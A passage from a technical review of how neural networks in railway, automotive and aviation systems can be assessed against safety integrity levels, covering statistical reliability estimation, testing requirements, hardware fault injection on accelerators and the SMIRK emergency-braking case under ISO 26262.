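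Siemens Mobility turned the problem into a student competition in 2021. The target was at most one dangerous misclassification in 1,000, which is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for functions that act on demand. The conditions were much easier than on a railway because all the labels were correct, the data points were independent, their distribution did not change, and the classes could be separated perfectly. Teams from 18 universities submitted 32 entries, using almost every known type of classifier.

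No team showed by theoretical argument that its classifier would meet the target. When the organisers tested the classifiers on new data, more than half did worse than their teams had predicted. A few met or nearly met the target in practice, some only by rejecting so many harmless points that a railway could not have used them. Neural networks and simpler methods did about equally well.

Part of the difficulty was mathematical. The classical bounds on a classifier's error add a safety margin to the error rate measured in validation. This margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. Assumptions about how the data arise can reduce the number of samples needed, as assuming a normal distribution did in the left/right example. Most teams avoided such assumptions, even where the points were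 visibly spread evenly over the plane and a statistical test could have supported assuming a uniform distribution.

Braband and Schäbe concluded in 2022 that researchers should start with such simple problems and solve them within the existing standards before asking for new ones. They knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. In 2020 they had named two ways to avoid the problem: use AI only where its errors are harmless, or have a simpler conventional system with the required SIL check every dangerous decision.

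## Estimating a network's failure probability from how it will be used

Braband and Schäbe reserve a share of the failure budget for a network, but a developer still has to show how often the network will be wrong in service. A test-set score is not enough to show this, because it depends on which inputs the testers chose. For example, a detector that fails in fog will fail more often on a foggy coast than in a desert. Reliability engineers describe the inputs that a system will meet in use with a probability distribution called an operational profile.

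Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, used the profile to link machine learning to IEC 61508. They start from what machine-learning researchers call the generalisation error:

G = Σ Op(x) × e(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. If each input is one demand on a safety function and each error is dangerous, G is the probability of failure on demand, and the per-demand SIL bands apply to the network directly.

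The simplest way to estimate G is to draw inputs at random from the profile and count the errors. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that also uses robustness tests on slightly altered inputs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) developed the method further and tested it on images and robots.

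### From cells to a failure probability

The first step is to divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that, in real image collections, two images with different correct labels always differ by at least some minimum distance, 2r. They estimate r from the labelled data and make the cells smaller than r. A tester who knows the label of one image in a cell then knows it for the whole cell, and can try thousands of slightly altered copies without asking a person to label them.

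The second step is to estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell. Dong and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small, smooth bump of probability on every recorded input and adds up the bumps. This needs no labels, so recordings from ordinary operation are enough.

In the third step, testers feed the network random inputs from each cell and count the errors. If a cell contains recorded inputs with different labels, Dong and colleagues set its error probability to 1. If a cell contains no recorded inputs, they treat the label the network gives most often in that cell as the correct one.

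The last step is to multiply each cell's error probability λᵢ by its share of use Opᵢ and add up the products. The table shows this for a classifier with only three cells (real cells would be far smaller).

| Cell | Share of use | Errors in tests | Error probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.90 | 10 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 10 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
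| Fog at night | 0.01 | 20 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| All | 1.00 | | | 0.0038 |

A failure probability of 0.0038 per demand is in the SIL 2 band (10⁻³ to 10⁻²). But both the shares and the error probabilities are estimates, so Dong and colleagues also calculate a variance:

V = Σ (λᵢ² V[Opᵢ] + Opᵢ² V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] V[λᵢ])

If the shares come from a log of 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation (the square root of V) is 0.00086, and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.0038 + 1.96 × 0.00086 = 0.0055, which is still SIL 2. Fog at night makes up 1% of use but contributes more than half of the failure probability and more than three quarters of the variance. Another 10,000 daylight images would therefore hardly improve the bound. If fog at night rose to 5% of use and daylight fell by the same amount, the failure probability would be 0.0118, and the same network would drop to SIL 1.

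### The measured failure probabilities

Dong and colleagues used the two-dimensional points of the Siemens challenge as their running example. They estimated r at 0.004013 and divided the unit square into 62,500 cells. They also created two similar artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense.

A full division into cells is impossible for images. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and just splitting each pixel's brightness range in two would give about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore trained another network, called a variational autoencoder, to summarise each image in a few numbers (8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs). They estimated the profile from these summaries and tested only the neighbourhoods of a sample of images. For each collection, they compared a normally trained network with an adversarially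 trained one, which had learned from images altered to mislead it.

They did not assign SILs. The last column shows which per-demand band of IEC 61508 each estimate would fall into.

| Data and network | Errors on test set | Estimated failure probability | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.0049 | SIL 2 |
| Sparse points | 8.0% | 0.0083 | SIL 2 |
| Dense points | 0.8% | 0.0052 | SIL 2 |
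| MNIST, normal training | 2.4% | 0.00047 | SIL 3 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.00018 | SIL 3 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.5% | 0.32 | none |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 0.097 | SIL 1 |

An assessor should not accept these levels. If the test set represents real use, as Dong and colleagues assume theirs does, the share of test inputs that the network gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of its failure probability. The two columns should then differ only by chance. Yet the normally trained MNIST network misclassified about 235 of 10,000 test digits, and its estimated failure probability is one-fiftieth of that error rate.

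For the two-dimensional points, the likely cause is how empty cells are labelled. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote for the cell's label, so its estimated error there is zero. Consistent with this, the gap is almost tenfold for the sparse points, where more cells are empty, and only 1.5-fold for the dense ones. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong if the network does worse than random guessing in some regions.

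For images, the method seems to count common inputs twice. Common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, and the weighting then increases their influence again. In the three-cell example, this would lower the result from 0.0038 to 0.0011. The MNIST sample was also as large as the whole collection, which includes the 60,000 training images, so it probably contained many digits that the network was trained on.

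The normally trained CIFAR-10 network shows the opposite discrepancy. It got 8.5% of the test images wrong but has an estimated failure probability of 32%, because the method adds random noise of up to a tenth of the brightness range to every image. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, but a camera may never produce such noise. Adversarial training nearly doubled this network's test errors but cut its estimated failure probability by two thirds, so whether it made the network better or worse depends on whether that assumption holds.

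The published confidence bounds also have a problem. For the Siemens points, Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. With that variance, their formula gives 0.0088; it gives the printed bound only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound for the sparse points rises to 0.016, which falls in SIL 1.

The method passed one check, on a medical decision tree with only 11 inputs, where its estimate matched the result of 100,000 random samples. That supports the arithmetic for small problems but gives little evidence of how well the method works on photographs.

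### Deriving the target for the network

Dong and colleagues worked out the required failure probability from the whole machine downwards instead of taking it from the SIL table. Their machine was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They listed possible deviations, such as a wrong or late output from the object detector, and traced each one to its consequences. From this they built fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures cause an accident. An engineer can set a tolerable accident probability at the top of the tree and calculate the failure probability required of the network at the bottom.

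They suggested basing the tolerable failure probability on the record of human divers and remote operators, but noted that such data may be lacking. The method therefore provides every step from test result to safety target except the target itself. It also covers only the naming of objects. Locating them, detecting them in time and tracking them would each need a separate measure.

To deal with runs of errors, they count only the image in which an object first comes into view, so each object is one demand. This makes it more plausible that the demands are independent, but it leaves everything after that image to the tracker, which they did not assess.

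A car's detector works continuously. With the earlier illustrative values (ten images a second, runs of 20 errors, one run in 10,000 hazardous), even the best MNIST estimate would give 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ hazardous failures per hour, about three times the limit for SIL 1.

### How much failure-free testing a level needs

Developers can avoid cells and labels altogether by running the system and waiting for failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with confidence C that the rate is no higher than λ, this probability may be at most 1 − C, so the required time is

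T = −ln(1 − C)/λ

The numerator is 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for IEC 61508. The table here adds the strict end of each band.

| Level | Loose end (per hour) | Hours at 95% | Strict end (per hour) | Hours at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ |
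| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |

In 2020 Braband and Schäbe asked for 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The first figure uses the strict end of the SIL's failure-rate band and the second uses the loose end, so SIL 4 appears to need only a hundred times as much evidence as SIL 1, when the ratio should be a thousand. In 2015 they had used the loose end for SIL 1, which gives 300,000 hours. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives a reason to use the strict end, which is that a component is only part of a safety function and so may get only a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate. Using the strict end for SIL 4 as well would require 3 × 10⁹ hours.

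A single vehicle running day and night would take 34,000 years to accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours. A million cars driven for 300 hours each per year would accumulate them in one year, but the manufacturer would have to sell the cars before it had the evidence.

Functions that act on demand need much less testing. By the 3/n rule for error-free test cases, the highest failure probability allowed at each level can be shown with 30 demands for SIL 1, 300 for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4. Tests on that scale are feasible, provided that the demands are independent and representative, but it is difficult for a network to pass all of them. Adler and Klaes use the SIL 4 target per demand as their example of a claim that AI can hardly meet in practice.

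### Evidence from earlier use

Safety standards let developers use operating experience under names such as "proven in use" or, for airborne hardware, "relevant service experience". The arithmetic is the same as for tests, but the operating hours come from an environment that nobody controlled. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives two cautionary examples.

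The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without failure before the first incident, a sixth of what SIL 1 would have required. In effect, they count each treatment as an hour. The second example is the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which had apparently worked on all its missions. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which accelerated faster sideways, and the software failed on the first flight.

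The railway standard EN 50129 recommended one million operating hours and at least two years of experience for SIL 3 and SIL 4. At 95% confidence, a million failure-free hours is only enough to support a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 1. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard gave no further explanation for its figure.

Experts disagree about how closely the new use must match the old. Schäbe and Braband ask for similar environments. They justify this with a limit theorem. If many rare and independent triggers can each cause a failure, the failures together occur at a roughly constant rate, whatever the details. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs be identical. They describe software with a maintenance mode that only a particular combination of inputs can start. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs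 in the new one, the software will fail despite its perfect record.

Lohn found that a network's accuracy declines gradually as images become less familiar, so testing it in conditions similar to those of its use may be enough to support a claim of one error in a hundred. It is not enough for SIL 4, because a new kind of image that appeared once in ten million hours and was always misclassified would by itself cause 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, ten times the limit.

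### What prior belief can save

The formula requires so many failure-free hours partly because it doesn't use anything else that is known about the system. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes before the tests, and updates it with the results. But an assessor who has to specify a whole distribution may make it too optimistic without noticing.

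Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the worst result. Zhao and colleagues proposed using it for neural networks in 2020.

Suppose that the belief is a confidence θ in a bound ε, and that the requirement is a failure probability of at most p, where p is larger than ε. The worst prior places θ exactly at ε and all the remaining probability just above p. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is

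θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the loose end of SIL 3, p is 10⁻³. With θ = 90% and ε = 10⁻⁴, the confidence reaches 95% after 830 demands, compared with about 3,000 without a prior. With θ = 50%, it takes 3,270 demands, so a weak belief saves nothing. (The comparison is rough, since Bayesian and classical confidence are different concepts.)

The assessor needs evidence for this belief, and Zhao and colleagues illustrate one source with inputs on a line. A verification tool proves that the network's output stays the same within some distance of each training example. If these proven stretches cover all but a share ε of the line, and inputs are spread evenly, the failure probability is at most ε. The assessor's doubts about the tool and the labels determine θ. Zhao and colleagues list justifying θ as an open challenge even in this simple case. For images, the proven regions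 would cover almost none of the input space.

They also saw a similarity to the "possible perfection" of conventional software. They divided the generalisation error into three parts, one due to the choice of architecture, one due to imperfect training, and one that no classifier could avoid because people disagree about the correct label. They argued that good development could justify some confidence that the first two parts are zero.

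### Why testing alone stops short of the highest levels

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) examines the limits of these methods. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is about even. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for catastrophic conditions in aircraft, would therefore take about 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

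Aircraft nevertheless get certified, because engineers examine the design closely enough to be confident that it has few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby state that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure support expecting another 10n. Most of this confidence comes from the prior, since the worst-case chance of surviving those 10n hours is 96.4% after the failure-free hours and was already at least 95% before the first test.

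Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with a technique called bootstrapping. Initially, confidence in a new aircraft type has to cover only its first year, when few copies are flying and the fleet accumulates perhaps 10⁵ hours. With the tenfold multiplier, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough. Experience from the first year then supports confidence in the second, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has objected that early passengers bear a higher risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but reply that the risk is tolerable from the start, as long as the prior confidence is justified.

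A neural network lacks that justification. Its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and cannot examine the design for faults, so Bloomfield and Rushby think neither the tenfold multiplier nor bootstrapping can be used. That leaves statistical testing, which they consider feasible, though demanding, for modest targets such as 10⁻³. The tests must be a random sample from an accurate operational profile, and the testers must be able to recognise every failure.

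Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers to place as little trust as possible in the network and to surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. This works well when the guard does not need AI, as with a speed limiter. A guard that prevents collisions must detect other vehicles, which usually takes another network, and they acknowledge that such cases are difficult. They suggest using diverse sensors and narrowly defined operating conditions to reduce the trust placed in each network.

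### When the profile or the network changes

All these calculations assume a fixed profile, but two users of the same large language model may give it entirely different tasks and so see different failure rates. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine tasks like the first test for every one like the second would see 13% errors, and a user with the opposite mix would see 41%.

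A developer can at least express uncertainty about the profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses ranges of probabilities, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does the same for teams of language models. In the latter's method, if mₖ of M logged inputs fall in a category, that category's share of use is between mₖ/(M + s) and (mₖ + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that represents prior ignorance. Suppose the log in the three-cell example had only 100 inputs, one of them in fog at night. With s = 2, that category's share would be between 1% and 3%, and the failure probability between 0.0037 and 0.0076. The range reflects how short the log is, but it doesn't account for the possibility that next winter will be foggier than the last.

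This kind of drift requires monitoring. Dong and colleagues propose re-estimating the profile from live data and recalculating the failure probability when the profile changes. The recalculation takes little work if the tests already cover the conditions that have become more common. If they don't, the developer has to collect new data while the system is in service with an outdated claim about its failure probability.

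Retraining is a greater problem, because it changes the network itself. Schäbe and Braband treat software after a bug fix as a different component, whose failure-free hours start again from zero. This argument is at least as strong for a network, since retraining can alter its response to any input. If a manufacturer updated the network every month in a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, no version would accumulate more than 2.5 × 10⁷ hours. Even without a failure, those hours would support a failure rate no lower than 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, so no version could be shown to meet more than SIL 2.

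Without updates, however, known errors would stay in service. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which repairing faults as they appear considerably improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect. Zhao and colleagues mention an extension of conservative Bayesian inference that carries over some evidence from an old version to its replacement. This requires grounds for believing the new version is no worse, and the developer has to know that there is a new version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on models that an outside supplier can change without notice.

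### A proposal for provable guarantees

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that no existing method provides a provable guarantee for a system that contains a network. Tools that prove robustness can handle only small networks or changes to a few parts of the input. Testing methods borrowed from software, such as measuring how many neurons the tests activate, may be unrelated to safety, because a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning.

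They propose working towards a statistical guarantee, a mathematically valid bound on the probability of failure, in two steps. The first is to analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, to find out which network errors lead to danger. The second is to analyse the network by itself. Formal methods would then translate the network's guarantees into guarantees for the system, and the system's requirements into requirements for the network.

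Before any of this, developers would improve the network by searching for failures and for decisions whose explanation makes no sense to a person. They would attempt a formal proof only once both searches found nothing. When the network stopped improving, they would calculate the guarantee.

The proposal has the same structure as the fault trees of Dong and colleagues, with stricter mathematics at each link. It is only a research programme so far. Bensalem and colleagues give no failure probability for any system and do not say which integrity level a guarantee could support. In 2020, two of them, Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, had suggested training networks to be possibly perfect, but in the 2023 paper they and their colleagues consider a perfect network unlikely for any real application because failures are too easy to find.

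## Hardware faults in the chip that runs the network

ISO 26262 covers the failure rate of the chip that runs the network, but not the error rate of the network itself. Besides wearing out, a chip can suffer a random fault when a neutron from the atmosphere strikes a memory cell and turns a stored 0 into a 1. The network may then give a wrong output for an image it would normally get right.

Engineers measure such failures in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours of operation, so the ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸ per hour equals 10 FIT. The target covers a whole function, so the camera, chip, wiring and brake controller have to share it. To check that a design meets the target, developers take component failure rates from databases, combine them in a fault tree and compare the result with the limit. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that only the higher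 levels require this calculation, and skips it for an ASIL B component. ASIL D also requires detecting 99% of permanent and transient faults, according to *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object* (Fernandes dos Santos, 2018).

### How fault injection gives a failure rate

Most research on hardware faults in neural networks concerns soft errors, in which a particle flips a bit without damaging the chip. Many soft errors have no effect on the output. Some crash the program, which the car's other systems can detect. The most dangerous ones cause silent data corruption, in which the network finishes normally but its output is wrong.

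Testers estimate how often this happens by fault injection. They run the network on an image and record the output. Then they run it again, flip a randomly chosen bit in a weight, a buffer or an arithmetic unit, and compare the two outputs. Thousands of such runs give the share of faults that corrupt the output. The failure rate of the chip is

FIT = Σ R × S × P

where the sum runs over the parts of the chip, R is the raw fault rate per megabit, S is the size of the part in megabits, and P is the share of faults that silently corrupt the output.

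*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) applies this formula to an accelerator, a chip specialised for running networks. Its main buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. At 20.49 FIT per megabit, the buffer has 125.5 bit flips in a billion hours. With one small network, 69.7% of the flips corrupted the output, which gives 87.5 FIT, almost nine times the ASIL D target. With a larger network, 0.16% did, or 0.2 FIT.

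Fault injection avoids the long failure-free road tests that such low rates would otherwise require, because the tester injects a fault in every run. A few thousand runs give a usable estimate of P. The raw rate R comes from separate radiation experiments. Here R is less certain than P, because Li and colleagues corrected a mistake in the published figure for an older generation of chips and then extrapolated from it.

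### Four image classifiers on one accelerator

Li and colleagues tested four networks. ConvNet has five layers and sorts small photographs into ten classes. AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN are deeper and sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. The accelerator was Eyeriss, a published research design that they scaled up to a newer manufacturing process. They did not have the circuit designs of the accelerators they studied, so they adapted a software simulator and matched each line of its code to a part of the hardware. They injected 3,000 faults into each part, one per run, and counted an output as corrupted if the top-ranked class changed.

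The table shows the resulting FIT when the accelerator stores numbers in a 16-bit fixed-point format. The totals are sums of the published figures.

| Network | Main buffer | Weight buffers | Other buffers | Arithmetic units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 87.5 | 62.7 | 6.4 | 0.84 | 157 |
| AlexNet | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3.2 |
| CaffeNet | 0.09 | 2.71 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 2.8 |
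| NiN | 0.04 | 3.90 | 0.00 | 0.004 | 3.9 |

These totals support a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that an unprotected accelerator can exceed the ISO 26262 limit by orders of magnitude. Only ConvNet exceeds 10 FIT, by a factor of 16, and such a small network is an unlikely choice for a car. The other three stay below 10 FIT, but they would still use about a third of the 10 FIT allowed for the whole function. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by the same team, treats 10 FIT as the limit for soft errors in the chip alone, but a chip that reached that limit would leave no allowance for failures in the camera or the brakes.

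The number format had an even larger effect than the choice of network. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, the exponent bits set the size of the number. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, whereas flipping the last bit changes it by only 0.00000006. Correct values in a network cluster around zero, so one enormous value can overwhelm the rest. Fixed-point formats limit the damage if their range is small. In AlexNet, 7.19% of faults in the arithmetic units corrupted the output when the fixed-point format could represent values up to about two million. The share was 240 times lower with a format that had the same number of bits but a maximum of about 32.

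A small range may also make the network less accurate. The 16-bit format in the table stops at 32 too, but correct values in AlexNet's first layer run from about −692 to 663, so the format clips some of them. The FIT figure doesn't include any resulting loss of accuracy, because testers compare each faulty run with a fault-free run in the same format.

### Protecting the accelerator

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each word so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit when it reads the word. If this worked perfectly in every buffer, ConvNet's total would fall from 157 FIT to 0.84. The check bits add the most storage, relative to the data they protect, in small buffers that the chip reads a few bits at a time, because the usual code adds 8 check bits to a 64-bit word but still needs 6 for a 16-bit word.

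Range checks add less overhead. Developers record the smallest and largest values in each layer during fault-free runs, add a margin of 10%, and treat any value outside that range as a fault. In a test with 180,000 injected faults, Li and colleagues found that the checks caught 92.5% of the harmful ones. The checks cut the accelerator's failure rate from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT with 16-bit ones. About one injected fault in ten was harmless but still triggered the checks.

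The team left ConvNet and the two fixed-point formats with small ranges out of this test because faults there seldom produce extreme values. Range checks therefore offer little help in the one case in the table that exceeds 10 FIT. A detection rate of 92.5% also falls short of the 99% that Fernandes dos Santos cites, unless an assessor counts harmless faults as covered. A later technique, Ranger, pulls extreme values back into the normal range instead of raising an alarm. In their retrospective, Li and colleagues report that it made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient without loss of accuracy.

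Designers can also change the circuits. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, studied a commercial product and had access to its circuit description. They injected over two million faults for each of three networks, and assumed that the memories already had error protection. They gave the accelerator a share of the chip's 10 FIT in proportion to its area on a chip like Tesla's self-driving computer. Depending on the version of the accelerator, this share is 1.2 to 2.7 FIT. (The paper prints 0.12 to 0.27, but its limits per run of the network match the larger figures.)

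All four versions missed the limit for ASIL D but met the one for ASIL B and C, which is ten times looser. The usual remedy is to run a complete second copy in step with the first, which doubles the area. Tyagi and colleagues reached ASIL D with 38% more area by duplicating only the two blocks that direct the flow of data and decode the weights, and hardening the storage cells in two others. Few measurements on a network's hardware or software lead so directly to a pass or fail at a given level. The result still depends on how the designers divide the budget, since the same accelerator would get a smaller share on a larger chip and might fail.

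Duplication can be switched on and off. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes an accelerator for satellites with a redundancy mode. In a simulation of 100,000 faults, this mode removed about 96% of the problematic cases.

### Transformers in a neutron beam

Many newer vision systems use transformers, networks that relate every part of an image to every other part. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on a small Google accelerator by placing the chips in a neutron beam at a British laboratory. One minute in the beam is equivalent to 1,844 years of natural exposure, so the 266 hours of testing represent about 29 million years, or 258 billion hours (the paper mistakenly gives 258 billion years). A chip with a rate of 10 FIT (failures per billion hours) would fail about 2,600 times in that period. Beam testing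 can therefore directly measure failure rates that would be very hard to observe in a fleet of cars.

ViT-16, the larger of two standard transformers, classified 97% of images correctly, compared with 93% for ViT-8. But silent corruptions were 5.3 times as frequent in ViT-16. Coelho and colleagues attribute this mainly to ViT-16 having twice as many attention heads, the units that relate the parts of the image to each other. A developer who chose the more accurate network would therefore need more hardware protection.

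Most of these corruptions only shifted the probabilities and did not change the predicted class. Errors in the first step, which converts the image into patches, were more harmful. Corruptions there changed the class 15% of the time in ViT-8 and 20% in ViT-16. Running this step twice as a safeguard would add little computation. A transformer that used overlapping patches had the lowest failure rate of the six, possibly because neighbouring patches preserve some of the information in a corrupted one.

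### Whether the injected faults are realistic

Beam time is scarce, so most studies inject faults in software, usually by flipping one bit at a time. Real faults often don't follow that pattern. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor for over three million simulator hours and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns. In beam tests, *Thinking Inside the Box* (Coelho, Sadati and colleagues, 2026) found that faults corrupted whole rectangular regions of a layer's output. Models of the actual circuits are more accurate but, as *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) points out, much slower than software injection.

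The software injector from the 2026 beam study reproduces the rectangular patterns. Its predicted FIT rates differed from the beam results by a factor of 1.7 on average. That is accurate enough to tell 1 FIT from 10 FIT, but a chip with a predicted rate of 7 FIT might still miss the ASIL D target.

P also depends on which bits a study flips. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) never flipped the highest exponent bit, to avoid infinite and invalid values, although flips in the high exponent bits do the most damage. Other studies flip only the most significant bit of each weight. A developer can't apply the P from either kind of study to all the bits in a memory.

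### From a wrong output to a hazard

The formula counts every changed output as a failure. Li and colleagues give an example in which a hardware fault makes a network label a truck as a bird, which could stop a car from braking. If the network had labelled the truck as a bus, the car would probably have braked anyway.

Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, traced how faults affected the movement of a simulated car. Their network, YOLOP, finds lane lines, drivable road and objects in a camera image. They flipped the most significant bit of each of more than seven million weights, one at a time, and measured how far the estimated centre of the lane moved. About 0.2% to 0.9% of the faults in the most sensitive layers were critical. The largest error was 4 cm on a straight road, 50 cm on a winding one, and 1.30 m when another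 vehicle moved into the lane.

Hegde and colleagues then tested 9,000 of the worst faults in simulated 23-second drives. In daylight, between 41% and 71% of them changed the steering wheel angle by less than 0.3 radians (17 degrees), and fewer than 10% changed it by more than one radian. These faults stayed in the weights for all 460 images of the drive. A tracker that can compensate for one bad image after a fault in an arithmetic unit would not help against a fault that lasts this long.

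Faults in layers 15 to 33 never moved the lane centre. Some of these layers mainly detect objects and drivable road, so a fault that is harmless for lane keeping might still make the network miss a pedestrian. Developers therefore need a separate P for each safety goal. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) reports that a single flipped bit in an object detector created more than 100 false objects in an image, or removed about 90% of the correct detections. The paper recommends counting the images in which a fault adds or removes objects, because the usual accuracy score for detectors can overstate or understate the danger.

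Fault injection cannot reveal mistakes that the network makes on working hardware. If the network misses a pedestrian both with and without a flipped bit, the tester records no corruption, so a network that never detected anyone could score perfectly. The earlier example detector, with its 1% error rate, would reach 1.8 million FIT without any hardware fault. That is 180,000 times the ASIL D hardware target, although that target does not cover errors of this kind.

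## A pedestrian detector under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

Three automotive documents apply to a camera network that triggers emergency braking. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers AI in road vehicles.

We use SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system, as an example because its developers published the requirements, the test results and the whole safety argument. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* how they built it in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real car. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes as hard as it can. A second network, part of what the developers call a safety cage, can veto the braking if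 the object looks unlike the training data.

### A level for each hazard

The SMIRK team identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

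The team did not assign ASILs. The ASILs in the table below are based on the rules of ISO 26262 and on our interpretation of the team's descriptions as S3 and C1 for a missed pedestrian and S3 and C3 for ghost braking.

| Hazard | Very common situation (E4) | Less common (E3) | Rare (E2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | ASIL B | ASIL A | QM |
| Ghost braking | ASIL D | ASIL C | ASIL B |

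Ghost braking comes out two levels stricter than a missed pedestrian in every column. A missed pedestrian is rated as more controllable because SMIRK only assists a driver, who is supposed to be watching the road. The exposure classes could widen the gap. Cars spend much of their time on open roads, whereas pedestrians seldom step in front of them, so an analyst could defend ASIL D for ghost braking and QM for a missed pedestrian. In a car without an attentive driver, a missed pedestrian would also be C3, the same controllability class as ghost braking.

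The ratings do not quite fit SMIRK's operational design domain, which excludes all other traffic. The team evidently rated the hazard for ordinary roads but tested the system on empty ones. Without a car behind, ghost braking at up to 70 km/h would probably cause light injuries at most, which suggests S1 and no higher than ASIL B, even in the most common situations.

### Which software methods still apply

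Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists software development methods and how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. For example, it makes no recommendation on running redundant software in parallel at ASIL A and B, recommends it at C, and highly recommends it at D.

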